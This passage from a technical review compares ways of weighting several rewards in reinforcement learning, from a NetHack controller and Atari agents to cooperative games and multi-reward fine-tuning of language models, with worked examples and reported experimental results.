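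The experiment also doesn't rule out that the gain comes from easier credit assignment over shorter periods. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 128 steps away matters, and the controller can reach it with one decision, while PPO needs 128. The runs were only a fifth as long as those in the main experiment, so a far-sighted controller might still help later in training.

Some of HBS's lead over PPO may also come from its extra rewards and not from having a controller. HBS had four rewards in addition to the one for exploring, while the PPO agent appears to have had none of these four. The controller's discount factor would make little difference if the controller's choices hardly mattered, for instance because almost any varied sequence of weights worked equally well.

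### Adding rewards one at a time

In another experiment, Matthews and colleagues started HBS and SOL with only the exploring and climbing rewards. They then added the rewards for food, armour and experience, in that order, and compared the scores after 40 billion steps. HBS generally did better as the number of rewards grew, while SOL did worse.

The number of choices alone does not explain SOL's decline. Going from two rewards to five raises the number of reward and length combinations from 16 to 40 in SOL. It raises the number of weight and length combinations from 72 to 1,944 in HBS, yet HBS's score improved.

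A more likely explanation is that an unhelpful choice harms SOL more than HBS. If SOL's controller chose at random, the character would pursue the exploring reward half the time with two options but only a fifth of the time with five. If HBS's controller chose at random from weights of 0, ½ and 1, exploring would have a positive weight two-thirds of the time, however many other rewards there were. The entropy bonus pushes both controllers towards random choices, so this difference probably matters most early in training. Mixing rewards also lets the character pick up food while it explores, instead of switching between the two.

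Matthews and colleagues suggest that the improvement could come from better exploration. The task reward itself measures how much of the dungeon the character sees, so any agent with a higher score has explored more in that sense. To explain the improvement, exploration has to mean that the agent tries more varied behaviour during training and so discovers strategies that other agents miss. The experiment didn't measure this variety. It also added the rewards in a single order, so it can't separate the effect of having more rewards from the usefulness of particular ones.

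### Tuning the weights by trial and error

Designers often add intrinsic rewards, which help an agent learn but are not the goal of the task, and each one needs a weight. Matthews and colleagues propose viewing HBS as an automatic way to tune these weights. The designer lists rewards that might be useful, perhaps only some of the time, and the controller chooses when to apply each one. The reward-count experiment supports this view, since the designer did not have to find and remove unhelpful rewards by hand.

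The simplest alternative is grid search, which trains a separate agent for every combination of weights. For the 81 combinations that Matthews and colleagues considered, five runs of 10 billion steps each would take about 4 trillion steps, compared with 200 billion for the five HBS runs. Each further reward would triple the number of steps, and even the best agent would have fixed weights.

Population-based training avoids many of these runs by changing the reward weights during training. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train a group of agents in parallel with different settings, such as learning rates. From time to time, an agent that is doing badly copies the network and settings of a better one, changes the settings slightly, and continues training.

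Their toy example closely resembles tuning reward weights. A learner tries to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²) but can only follow the slope of 1.2 − (a·x² + b·y²), where a and b are weights. Both x and y start at 0.9. A learner with weights (1, 0) brings x to zero and leaves y unchanged, for a score of 0.39, and a learner with weights (0, 1) does the reverse. If one copies the other's x and y and then shifts its weights, it can reduce both numbers and approach the maximum of 1.2.

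Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) applied the method to reward weights in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a team game in which winning is too rare a signal to learn from directly. Each agent had its own reward values for 13 kinds of game event, such as capturing a flag. When a weaker agent copied a stronger one, each copied value had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. The finished agents won more often than strong human players, while an agent with hand-tuned rewards stopped improving below that level. The finished agents also had a different network design from the hand-tuned one, so the reward values don't explain all of the difference in performance.

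These values changed over the course of training but not in response to events within a match. Population-based training also favours whatever works soonest. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) warns that this can lead to poor performance later. In NetHack, HBS trailed for 5 billion steps, so a method that kept copying the current leader might have discarded it.

### Never Give Up and Agent57

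Two agents for Atari video games come closer to HBS, because a single network learns to follow many weightings. The earlier one is the subject of *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020). Its reward is

r = r_task + β·r_novelty

The novelty reward is larger for situations unlike those the agent has already seen in the current game, and larger still if they were also rare in earlier games. The network learns a separate behaviour for each value of β in a fixed list. At β = 0, the agent pursues only the game's own reward and uses the highest discount factor, 0.997, while the most exploratory behaviour uses 0.99. Never Give Up picks a behaviour at random at the start of each game, whether or not that behaviour is helping.

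*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) replaced the random choice with a bandit, an algorithm that learns which of several options scores best while continuing to try the others. Each option is a pair of values for β and the discount factor. During training, the bandit picks a pair at random half of the time. Otherwise it favours pairs that have recently led to high scores or that it has rarely tried. It uses only the last 160 games, because the best pair can change as the agent improves.

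Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games, compared with 51 for Never Give Up. The bandit was one of several changes, and it helped even in an agent without a novelty reward, where it could choose only the discount factor. In *Skiing*, the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run. A discount factor of 0.9999 was high enough to beat the human benchmark in that game, but using it for every game made training very unstable. With the bandit, the agent could use a high value only where it helped. So tuning for long-range planning can be worthwhile, even if it does not explain HBS's lead in NetHack.

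The bandit chooses a policy before the game starts and learns only from the final score, so it cannot react to what happens during the game. *β-DQN* (2025) describes a more recent agent that still picks one policy per game in this way. The table compares how freely each method can change the weights.

| Method | How it sets the weights | When the weights can change |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search | Compares finished agents | Never |
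| Population-based training | Copies better agents and makes small changes | Between stretches of training |
| Never Give Up | Draws at random | Between games |
| Agent57 | Learns from recent scores | Between games |
| HBS | Learns to choose from the current situation | Every 1 to 128 steps |

### Better play or better practice?

HBS may do well because its controller adapts the weights to the situation, which produces behaviour that no single weighting would. Changing the weights may instead give the low-level policy better practice, because a character that sometimes climbs, fights or stops to eat reaches situations that a pure explorer rarely sees. Or the controller may have found a better average weighting than the designers did.

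Two earlier studies show how much practice alone can matter. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze or push a block. Hierarchical agents learned these tasks, while ordinary agents made almost no progress. Nachum and colleagues then trained an ordinary "shadow" agent, taking 30% of its training data from a hierarchical agent and the rest from its own attempts. It performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, so most of the benefit came from the data.

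They also trained five ordinary agents on the task reward and picked one at random to act for several steps at a time. This matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks without any learned controller. The result may not carry over to NetHack, because their best hierarchical agents set target positions for the robot rather than weighting rewards.

*When should agents explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) compared different ways of dividing time between pursuing the score and exploring in seven Atari games. Agents that switched between the two within a game did better than those that chose once per game or separately at every step. The agents only pursued the score during evaluation, so the benefit must have come from what they learned in training. In a comparison on two games, agents that switched when their predictions had gone wrong learned better than agents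 that switched at regular intervals, even though both explored for the same share of the time.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Similar controls would help explain the NetHack results. The table gives each control's expected score relative to HBS if only one of the explanations were true.

| Control | Adapting the weights during play matters | Varied practice matters | A better average weighting matters |
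|---|---|---|---|
| The controller learns which weights to use but cannot see the game | Lower | Similar | Similar |
| The trained low-level policy plays under its best single weighting | Lower | Similar | Similar |
| A new agent trains and plays under that single weighting | Lower | Lower | Similar |

Matthews and colleagues tried a limited version of the last control, using a fixed sum of rewards. Its lower score is only weak evidence against the average-weighting explanation, because they tried so few combinations.

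A thorough test would also have to allow for changes during training. When Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues retrained an agent using only the final settings from population-based training, it did worse than the agent whose settings had changed along the way. HBS's controller can also favour different weights early and late in training. A fairer test would therefore give the new agent the controller's average weights from each stage, without letting those weights respond to events in the game.

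Training with random weights would test whether the controller needs to learn. Researchers could train the low-level policy on randomly drawn weights, each held for as long as in HBS, and then have it play with the single fixed weighting that performs best. If this agent matched HBS, varied practice would be enough to explain the gain. If it fell short but a controller with no access to game observations matched HBS, the choice of weights would matter but not when each is used.

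HBS was already ahead of PPO after 8 billion steps, so researchers could run these controls with a fifth of the compute used in the main experiment. They would need longer runs to check whether the explanation changes later in training.

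## How does varying reward weights compare with other ways of producing diverse policies?

If varied practice explains HBS's NetHack score, other ways of producing diverse policies might work as well as varying reward weights. Researchers have developed several, which use different criteria for whether two policies differ.

### What counts as different?

So far, two policies have counted as different if their vector returns differ. Designers can also compare the states that policies visit, or what the policies do when another agent changes its behaviour. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two chefs who take different paths through a kitchen but both only carry onions. The chefs visit different states, but a colleague who needs someone to serve the soup has the same problem with either of them. If the component rewards count onions and servings, the two chefs'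 vector returns can also be equal.

Two policies can also visit the same states but follow different strategies. In the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare. The table shows what a hunter earns.

| Hunter's choice | Partner chooses the stag | Partner chooses a hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | −50 |
| Hare | 3 | 1 |

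Suppose the hunters play ten rounds. One policy always chooses the stag, and another starts with the stag and then copies the partner's previous choice. With a partner who always chooses the stag, both policies choose the stag every round and earn 40 each. With a partner who always chooses hares, the first earns −500 and the second −41.

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measure how similar two pairs' strategies are by swapping partners between pairs that trained together. The similarity is the total return after the swap divided by the total before it. If each pair earns 100 before the swap and 20 after it, their similarity is 0.2.

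### Reward randomisation

Both hunters do best if they both choose the stag, but learners rarely reach this outcome. If the partner chooses the stag with probability p, a hunter who also chooses it earns 4p − 50(1 − p) on average, while one who chooses a hare earns 3p + (1 − p). The stag is better only when p is above 51/52, or about 98%. A learner that starts with a random policy therefore almost always shifts towards hares, which makes the stag even less attractive to its partner. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, prove that with these payoffs such learners have at most a 3.8% chance of ending up hunting the stag.

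Now suppose catching the stag together still earns 4 but every other outcome earns 0. Choosing the stag earns 4p and choosing a hare earns nothing, so both learners move towards the stag whenever p is above zero. If the designer then restores the original payoffs, p is already close to 1 and neither hunter gains by switching to hares. Tang and colleagues tested this over ten rounds of the original game, in which two hunters can earn at most 80 between them. Pairs trained on the original payoffs earned 20, and pairs trained on the altered payoffs earned 74.8.

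Each payoff is a weight on one kind of event, so the designer has only changed the reward weights. Reward randomisation does this without knowing in advance which weights will help:

1. Draw several weight vectors at random. They can include negative weights.
2. Train a separate set of policies for each vector.
3. Evaluate all the policies on the original reward.
4. Continue training the best ones on the original reward.

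Tang and colleagues prove that, for any stag hunt, N random sets of payoffs produce the cooperative outcome at least once with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. For ten sets, this lower bound is 99.4%, however large the penalty for hunting the stag alone.

They also tested the method in *Agar.io*, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two agents could catch fast-moving cells more easily by surrounding them, but the larger agent could also eat its partner. The researchers varied the bonus for eating the partner and how much the two agents shared their rewards. In the aggressive version of the game, losing mass carried no penalty.

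| Training method | Reward, standard version | Reward, aggressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Original reward, best of several random seeds | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Random weights, best policy | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Random weights, after further training | 4.3 | 8.9 |

In the standard version, random weights alone did no better than different random seeds, which change only the chance events in training. In the aggressive version, random weights helped a great deal, and the best ones gave no bonus for eating the partner. Tang and colleagues had seen in the standard version that this bonus could end cooperation. One agent ate the other by accident and earned a large reward, and both eventually learned to hunt alone. Removing the bonus probably protected early cooperation in the same way as removing the reward for hares.

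The varied policies were also useful as training opponents. In a grid game where two agents can catch a monster together or eat apples alone, Tang and colleagues trained an agent against policies from four weight vectors and tested it against policies from four others. With a cooperative partner, the agent made about 21 joint catches on average. With a partner that only ate apples, it made fewer than three and ate about 14 apples.

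Tang and colleagues trained a single weight-conditioned policy in *Agar.io*, with new random weights for each episode. Learning was unstable, and the policy behaved almost identically under all weights. They suggest that training favoured the weights under which rewards were easiest to earn. Later methods, such as D³PO, were designed to prevent this kind of collapse, so the result is a reason to check weight-conditioned policies carefully, but not to rule them out.

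### Training partners for a cooking game

Researchers now use random reward weights to create partners for zero-shot coordination, in which an agent has to work with a partner it has never met. A common test is *Overcooked*, where two chefs put onions in a pot, cook them and serve the soup. Partners trained with different random seeds can behave too similarly. Teiletche and colleagues found that such partners mostly fetched onions, and that agents trained with them put no onions in the pot when they met new partners, even partners that left this job to them.

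Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, added six weighted rewards, such as ones for picking up a dish or standing near a pot, to the reward for delivering soup. For each of ten weight vectors, they trained a group of varied partners, and one agent to cooperate with all of them. The ten agents then voted on each action. The table shows the average delivery reward in three kitchens with partners trained on other random weights.

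| How the ten weight vectors were chosen | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over each weight's range | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Picked by a network that predicts the reward | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Proposed by a language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Drawn at random | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Same weights ten times | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |

All five versions used TrajeDi, which already rewards partners for following different paths. The last row also has ten voting agents, so the gains over it come from the weights, not from voting. This is good evidence that varied weights add something beyond varied paths. However, the test partners also came from random weights, which favours agents that trained with such partners. People or hand-written programs might cooperate differently.

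More variety in the weights did not always help. The weights from the network had the smallest spread of the four varied sets, but they gave the best result in two kitchens. Randomly drawn weights had a wider spread and gave worse results, partly because some of them produced policies that cooked poorly.

Powell and colleagues also tested Hidden-Utility Self-Play, an earlier method that trains one agent against partners with random reward weights. It scored only 26.8, 14.8 and 24.9. However, it had a single agent while the other methods had ten, so the low scores do not show that its partners were worse.

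An agent also has to learn how to use a diverse set of training partners. Ni and colleagues created partners by drawing a random reward for each kind of game event, with smaller rewards for frequent events such as adding an onion. They note that a single agent trained with all the partners often learns one compromise strategy that works reasonably well with everyone. So they grouped partners that cooperated well with each other, trained a specialist for each group, and chose a specialist during play by predicting what the new partner intended to do. The specialists matched or beat the single agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the chefs could see only part of the kitchen. Increasing the number of training partners from 5 to 75 in the hardest kitchen improved the specialists' results more than the single agent's.

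Weighted rewards are also used in testing. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes partners that were trained on weighted game events and never used in the main agent's training.

### Skills that a discriminator can tell apart

A designer can also ask for variety directly, without writing any component rewards. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method known as DIAYN that does this. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a skill number z and gives it to the policy. A discriminator, a network that sees the states the agent visits, tries to guess the number. The policy's reward in state s is

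r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill, and p is the probability of drawing that skill. With eight equally likely skills and logarithms to base 2, the reward is 0 when q is 1/8, the chance level, and 3 when q is 1. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) interprets the average reward as the logarithm of the effective number of skills, so an average of 2 corresponds to four distinct skills.

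The designer only has to choose the number of skills and which inputs the discriminator receives. Without any task reward, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards and do flips. A simulated ant learned to walk along many curved paths, although none of its skills took it in a straight line.

The reward stops growing once the discriminator is certain. If two skills each keep a dungeon character on its own square, the discriminator can tell them apart perfectly even when the squares are adjacent, so moving further apart adds no reward. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore add an entropy bonus, which rewards acting partly at random. Random movement makes nearby skills harder to tell apart, so the skills have to spread out to stay distinguishable. But they can still differ in ways that serve no purpose. In NetHack, one skill could drop the character's sword and another the helmet,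 and a discriminator that saw the inventory could tell them apart.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DIAYN also discourages two skills from visiting the same state. Skills can still share a corridor if they separate later, but useful fighting and eating skills may need the same rooms throughout the game.

A controller can choose among the trained skills. Eysenbach and colleagues used one to get the cheetah over hurdles and the ant through a series of waypoints, and it outperformed several non-hierarchical methods. The ant did better when the discriminator received only the position of its centre of mass. This restriction directed the algorithm toward differences in location rather than posture, much as a component reward would have.

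Tang and colleagues compared DIAYN with reward randomisation in the monster game. They trained ten DIAYN skills, picked the best pair and continued training it on the game's reward, but the pair earned less than the policies from random weights. The setup favoured random weights in two ways. One of the weighted rewards was for catching the monster together, so the designer had already pointed to the best strategy. Tang and colleagues also let their own method adjust its value estimates to the original reward before the final training, a step they describe as important for stability, but did not do this for DIAYN.

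### Different ways to do the same task well

Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, look for variety among policies that all perform a task well. They first train a policy on the task reward alone. Each later policy has to differ from the earlier ones while earning at least 90% of the first policy's reward:

maximise diversity, subject to v ≥ 0.9·v*

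Here v is the new policy's average task reward and v* is the first policy's. The algorithm compares policies by their successor features, in this case the average value of each feature per step. A feature can be any measured quantity, such as the height of a joint.

The diversity reward is also a weighted sum, but the algorithm chooses the weights. If the first policy averages 0.8 on one feature and 0.1 on another, the algorithm trains the second policy with weights of −0.8 and −0.1, so the second policy mainly avoids the first feature. When there are several earlier policies, the algorithm calculates this reward for each and uses the lowest.

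The balance between diversity and the task has to change during training. Suppose a policy must earn at least 90% of the best possible task reward, which is 1. One policy earns 1 on the task and 0 for diversity, and another earns 0.8 and 1. An equal mixture of the two earns 0.9 and 0.5, which is the most diversity the requirement allows. With fixed weights, the highest-scoring policy would be one of the original two, or all their mixtures would tie. Zahavy and colleagues instead give the task more weight when the policy falls below 90% and less when it is above.

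A simulated two-legged walker learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, and with its legs spread. A simulated dog learned to stand on three legs, whereas without the diversity reward it always stood on four. When Zahavy and colleagues replaced their diversity reward with a discriminator like DIAYN's, they saw less variety. They suggest that the policies were already distinguishable, so the discriminator did little to make them differ further. They judged the variety by watching the policies, because researchers have no agreed measure of it.

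The designer must supply a task reward and suitable features, and the method can still repeat itself. If all features are non-negative, a policy whose features are all zero gets the highest possible diversity reward, and so does an exact copy of it. The 90% requirement often rules out such an inactive policy, but not always. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) avoids the problem by using the distance ℓ from each policy to its nearest neighbour. One version gives each policy a score of

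0.5·ℓ² − 0.2·ℓ⁵/ℓ₀³

where ℓ₀ is the distance the designer wants. If ℓ₀ is 1, the score is 0.12 at a distance of 0.5, 0.30 at 1 and −0.39 at 1.5. An exact copy scores zero, and policies have no reason to move further apart than the designer asked. *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (2023) later used the same idea for robot navigation.

### Keeping the best policy of each kind

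Quality-diversity search, which comes from evolutionary computing, keeps an archive of policies. In a common version called MAP-Elites, the designer chooses a few measurements of behaviour, such as how often each of a robot's feet touches the ground, and divides their ranges into cells. The algorithm makes small random changes to policies in the archive, tests the results, and keeps the policy with the highest task reward in each cell. The variety comes from the archive, so the objective doesn't need a diversity term. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) notes that two newer methods in this family, DCG-ME and QD-PG, have no visible diversity term in their objectives either.

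An archive can keep policies that no choice of reward weights would select. If it measures policies by their returns on exploring and eating, the earlier policy that earned (0.45, 0.45) can have its own cell. So can policy D from the original fork, even though another passage earns more of both rewards. Keeping D is wasteful unless its passage contains a key that neither reward counts.

This coverage requires a lot of computation when there are many measurements. Dividing five of them into ten intervals each gives 100,000 cells, and the algorithm has to test at least one policy for every cell it fills. The designer also has to choose measurements that matter, just as with component rewards.

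### Chosen axes or open-ended variety?

The gap between weighted rewards and skill discovery depends partly on the number of component rewards. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that every corner of the polytope of achievable state visits is optimal for some reward function. A designer with a separate component reward for every state could therefore reach every corner by changing the weights. Writing that many rewards is impossible in a game with billions of states, and five hand-written rewards reach only a small part of the polytope. DIAYN can find behaviours outside that part, but its objective doesn't favour useful ones.

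Weights also make behaviours easier to understand and choose. A designer can guess what a dungeon character with a high eating weight will do, but has to watch a DIAYN skill to find out what it does. A controller that selects among the weighted policies starts with options the designer expects to be relevant to the task.

However, naming a reward after a behaviour doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Teiletche and colleagues had a language model describe different ways of playing four cooperative games, then turn each description into either a program that controlled a partner or a reward function for training one. The same model judged that the programmed partners followed their descriptions in 66% of trials, against 43% for the partners trained on rewards. Agents that practised with the programmed partners also cooperated better with new partners in all four games. The experiment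 didn't test weighted sums, because each behaviour had its own reward function. Still, it suggests that designers who can program behaviours directly may get variety more reliably that way.

These 2026 experiments compare sources of training partners rather than sources of behaviours for a controller to choose from. Matthews and colleagues did not try discovered skills in NetHack. Replacing the 243 weight vectors in HBS with 243 DIAYN skills, while keeping the same controller and amount of training, would show whether the hand-written rewards matter or any varied set of behaviours is enough.

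## Can weighted rewards steer language models in the same way?

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, can also learn from several rewards at once. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, the text so far is the state, and the reward usually arrives only when the reply is finished. Some rewards come from reward models, which are networks trained to predict which replies people prefer. One might score helpfulness and another harmlessness. Other rewards come from simple checks, such as whether a maths answer is correct or short enough.

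Developers train the model on a weighted sum of these rewards and usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without that penalty, the model can learn to get high scores from an imperfect reward model while its replies get worse.

### What the drift penalty does to trade-offs

With the penalty, training tries to maximise

E[w·R(y)] − β·D

Here R(y) is the list of component rewards for a reply y, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the starting model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy for a single reward. With a weighted sum in place of that reward, the probability of each reply is proportional to

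π₀(y) · exp(w·R(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. If the starting model finds all replies equally likely, this is the formula for an agent with an entropy bonus.

Suppose a model can answer a risky question fully, cautiously or not at all, and these replies score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) for helpfulness and harmlessness. Without a penalty, the best policy switches from always cautious to always full when the helpfulness weight passes 0.7. If β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to give each reply, the share of full answers rises gradually, from 26% at a weight of 0.6 to 50% at 0.7 and 73% at 0.8. At β = 0.01, the share rises much more sharply, from 2% at a weight of 0.66 to 98% at 0.74. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also finds that weak penalties tend to concentrate the best policy on few replies.

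The penalty can also keep a behaviour uncommon whatever the weights. If the starting model is 99 times as likely to answer cautiously as fully, then at β = 0.1 only 17% of replies are full answers, even with all the weight on helpfulness.

The penalty also weakens an earlier guarantee. Without it, shifting weight toward one of two rewards never lowers the optimal return on that reward. With a penalty, it can. If β is 0.5 and two replies that are equally likely before training earn (0.1, 1) and (0, 0), the first reply has a probability of 75% under equal weights but only 55% when all the weight is on the first reward. The return on that reward falls although its weight has doubled, because the two rewards together moved the model further from its starting point.

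### Averaging the parameters of separate models

The most direct way to offer many trade-offs is to train one model for each weight vector. *Rewarded soups* (2023) introduced a method that requires less training. It trains one copy of the starting model per reward, then averages the copies' parameters, the numbers a network learns. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each parameter of the new model is 0.8 times its value in the first copy plus 0.2 times its value in the second. A new weight vector requires only another round of averaging, with no further training.

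The copies need the same architecture and starting point. A toy network that multiplies its two parameters shows why. It outputs 1 with parameters (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but 0 with their average, (0, 0). Copies that start from the same model usually stay similar enough to average, but their training doesn't ensure that the averages are good. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best model for a weighted sum of rewards may not be any of these averages.

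*Conditioned Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) reports this weakness in models trained to summarise news articles under three rewards. The averaged models did best at the corners of the simplex, where all the weight is on one reward and no averaging takes place. At intermediate weights, a model trained on many different weightings outperformed them.

### Giving the weights to one model

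That model is a weight-conditioned policy. In one version, the designer writes the weights into the prompt, so changing them only requires changing a few words. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) start each prompt with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Their method, MAESTRO, then trains the model on the matching weighted sum of rewards.

MAESTRO also chooses which weights to train on. Lee and colleagues first tried three fixed Dirichlet distributions. The one concentrated on balanced weights was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training towards weights under which the model earns a low weighted return. But a low return doesn't always mean the model is poorly trained. At the original fork, a perfect policy earns 0.7 for balanced weights and 1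 at the corners, so a method like this could keep training on weights for which the model can't improve.

In a test with two rewards, MAESTRO took 9 hours to train on one graphics processor. Training two copies for averaging took 18.5 hours, and training eleven separate models took 102 hours. MAESTRO's trade-offs were as good as or better than those of the separate models, and clearly better than those of two other methods that train a single model.

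A model can also fail to respond to weights in its prompt. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, prompted models needed about 60,000 training steps before their behaviour changed much with the weights, compared with about 10,000 for models whose parameters depended directly on the weights.

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) uses such a model. Its method, LambdaMix, freezes the starting model and gives each reward an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. As in a rewarded soup, the weight vector determines how much of each adapter to add, but LambdaMix trains the adapters together. For each update, it picks a weight vector, mixes the adapters accordingly, generates eight replies per prompt, and combines the rewards using the same weights. After training, a new weight vector requires only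 mixing the adapters again.

Karouzos and Aletras tested whether both uses of the weights were necessary. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on prompts where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Each range is the difference between the highest and lowest average scores across eleven weight vectors.

| What varied during training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range |
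|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter mixture and reward weights | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Adapter mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Varying only the mixture or only the reward weights was no better than varying neither. If only the mixture varies, every mixture learns the same balance of rewards. If only the reward weights vary, the model gets no information about which weights apply, so it learns a compromise.

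With the complete method, the model's behaviour tracked the weights well. As the helpfulness weight rose in ten steps, average helpfulness fell only once and average harmlessness never rose. When asked about manipulative marketing, the model refused if all the weight was on harmlessness. With equal weights, it explained scarcity tactics but warned against fake countdown timers. On maths problems with formatting rules, a 27-billion-parameter model went from 47% to 95% correct as the weight on correctness rose, while its compliance with the rules fell from 98% to 75%.

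A prompted model trained on the same number of replies had a helpfulness range of only 0.30. That comparison may understate what prompting can do, because training lasted just 500 updates and Wang and colleagues found that prompted models are slow to learn to respond to the weights. On Olmo 3 7B, one of the four models, LambdaMix had a lower hypervolume than a method that trains separate adapters and then a router to choose among them.

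### Combining models as they write

Shi and colleagues leave the parameters alone and combine the models' predictions. They train one model per reward with the same drift penalty, so each model's probability for a reply is proportional to π₀·exp(Rᵢ/β). Raising these probabilities to the powers w₁ to wₙ and multiplying them gives

π₀ · exp((w₁·R₁ + … + wₙ·Rₙ)/β)

because the weights sum to one. This is exactly the best policy for the weighted sum, with no further training.

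Computing this for every possible reply is impossible, so their method applies the rule to one token at a time. Suppose the helpful model starts its reply with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20%, while the harmless model starts with "Sure" 10% of the time and "Sorry" 90%. With equal weights, the scores are √(0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28 for "Sure" and √(0.2 × 0.9) = 0.42 for "Sorry", so the reply starts with "Sorry". With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, it starts with "Sure".

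The shortcut has the same flaw as additive value composition, because each model's prediction for a token reflects how that model would continue alone.

Even so, the method earned 12.8% more reward overall than averaging parameters when three rewards had equal weights. It did worse than separately trained models at balancing harmlessness and humour. A new weight vector needs no computation in advance, but every reply takes more computation because all the models have to run for each token. Wang and colleagues found that a similar method with two models took nearly twice the usual time to generate text. The models also need to divide text into the same tokens.

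### Putting the rewards on one scale

Many of these systems use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It writes several replies to the same prompt and judges each against the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

When there are several rewards, developers usually add them before applying this formula. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this can give different total rewards the same advantage. Suppose a group has two replies, and each can earn a point for correctness and a point for format. If one reply earns nothing, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one point or two. Their method standardises each reward separately before adding them, which gives 0.71 for one point and 1.41 for two.

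They trained small models to call software tools correctly and in the right format. Averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters made accurate calls 32.8% of the time with the new method and 30.2% with ordinary GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7% of the time with the new method, compared with 76.3% with GRPO.

*BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding the rewards before standardising gives equal advantages to replies with the same weighted sum, even if their individual rewards differ. This is a flaw only if the designer wants something other than the weighted sum. Standardising each reward first changes what the weights mean, as it did for Rownak and colleagues' truck. If one of eight replies passes a check, the gap between passing and failing is 2.8 after standardising, compared with 1.9 if four pass. Equal weights therefore give more influence to whichever check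 has the more lopsided results in that group.

Karouzos and Aletras found mixed results from standardising each reward first. This raised hypervolume for all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the two reward models could have different scales. It helped only two of four models on maths, where both rewards already lay between 0 and 1, and neither of two models on rewriting comments to hide personal details.

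Even when rewards share a common scale, changing their weights may have little effect. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for correct maths answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers, a condition that a weighted sum cannot express. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Reducing the length weight also had a more predictable effect with this reward.

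A format check may concern only a few tokens, but GRPO and GDPO apply its advantage to the whole reply. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates which tokens matter for each reward by comparing the model's predictions with and without the information that the check uses. On database queries, detailed instructions and tool calls, models trained this way learned faster and performed better than those trained with the comparison methods.

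### Changing the weights during training

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) change the weights during training to produce one good model rather than a range of trade-offs. They use three rewards for maths answers: correctness, brevity and clear steps.

Their first method keeps the proportions that the user chose. After each update, it measures how much the model has added to the hypervolume of the results so far, then multiplies the next weighted rewards by a number between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the model has added more. The multiplier changes how strongly the model learns at each step, but it can't change which policy is best. Under standard GRPO it should have almost no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. The small and inconsistent differences that Lu and colleagues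 report for GRPO may therefore be mostly due to chance.

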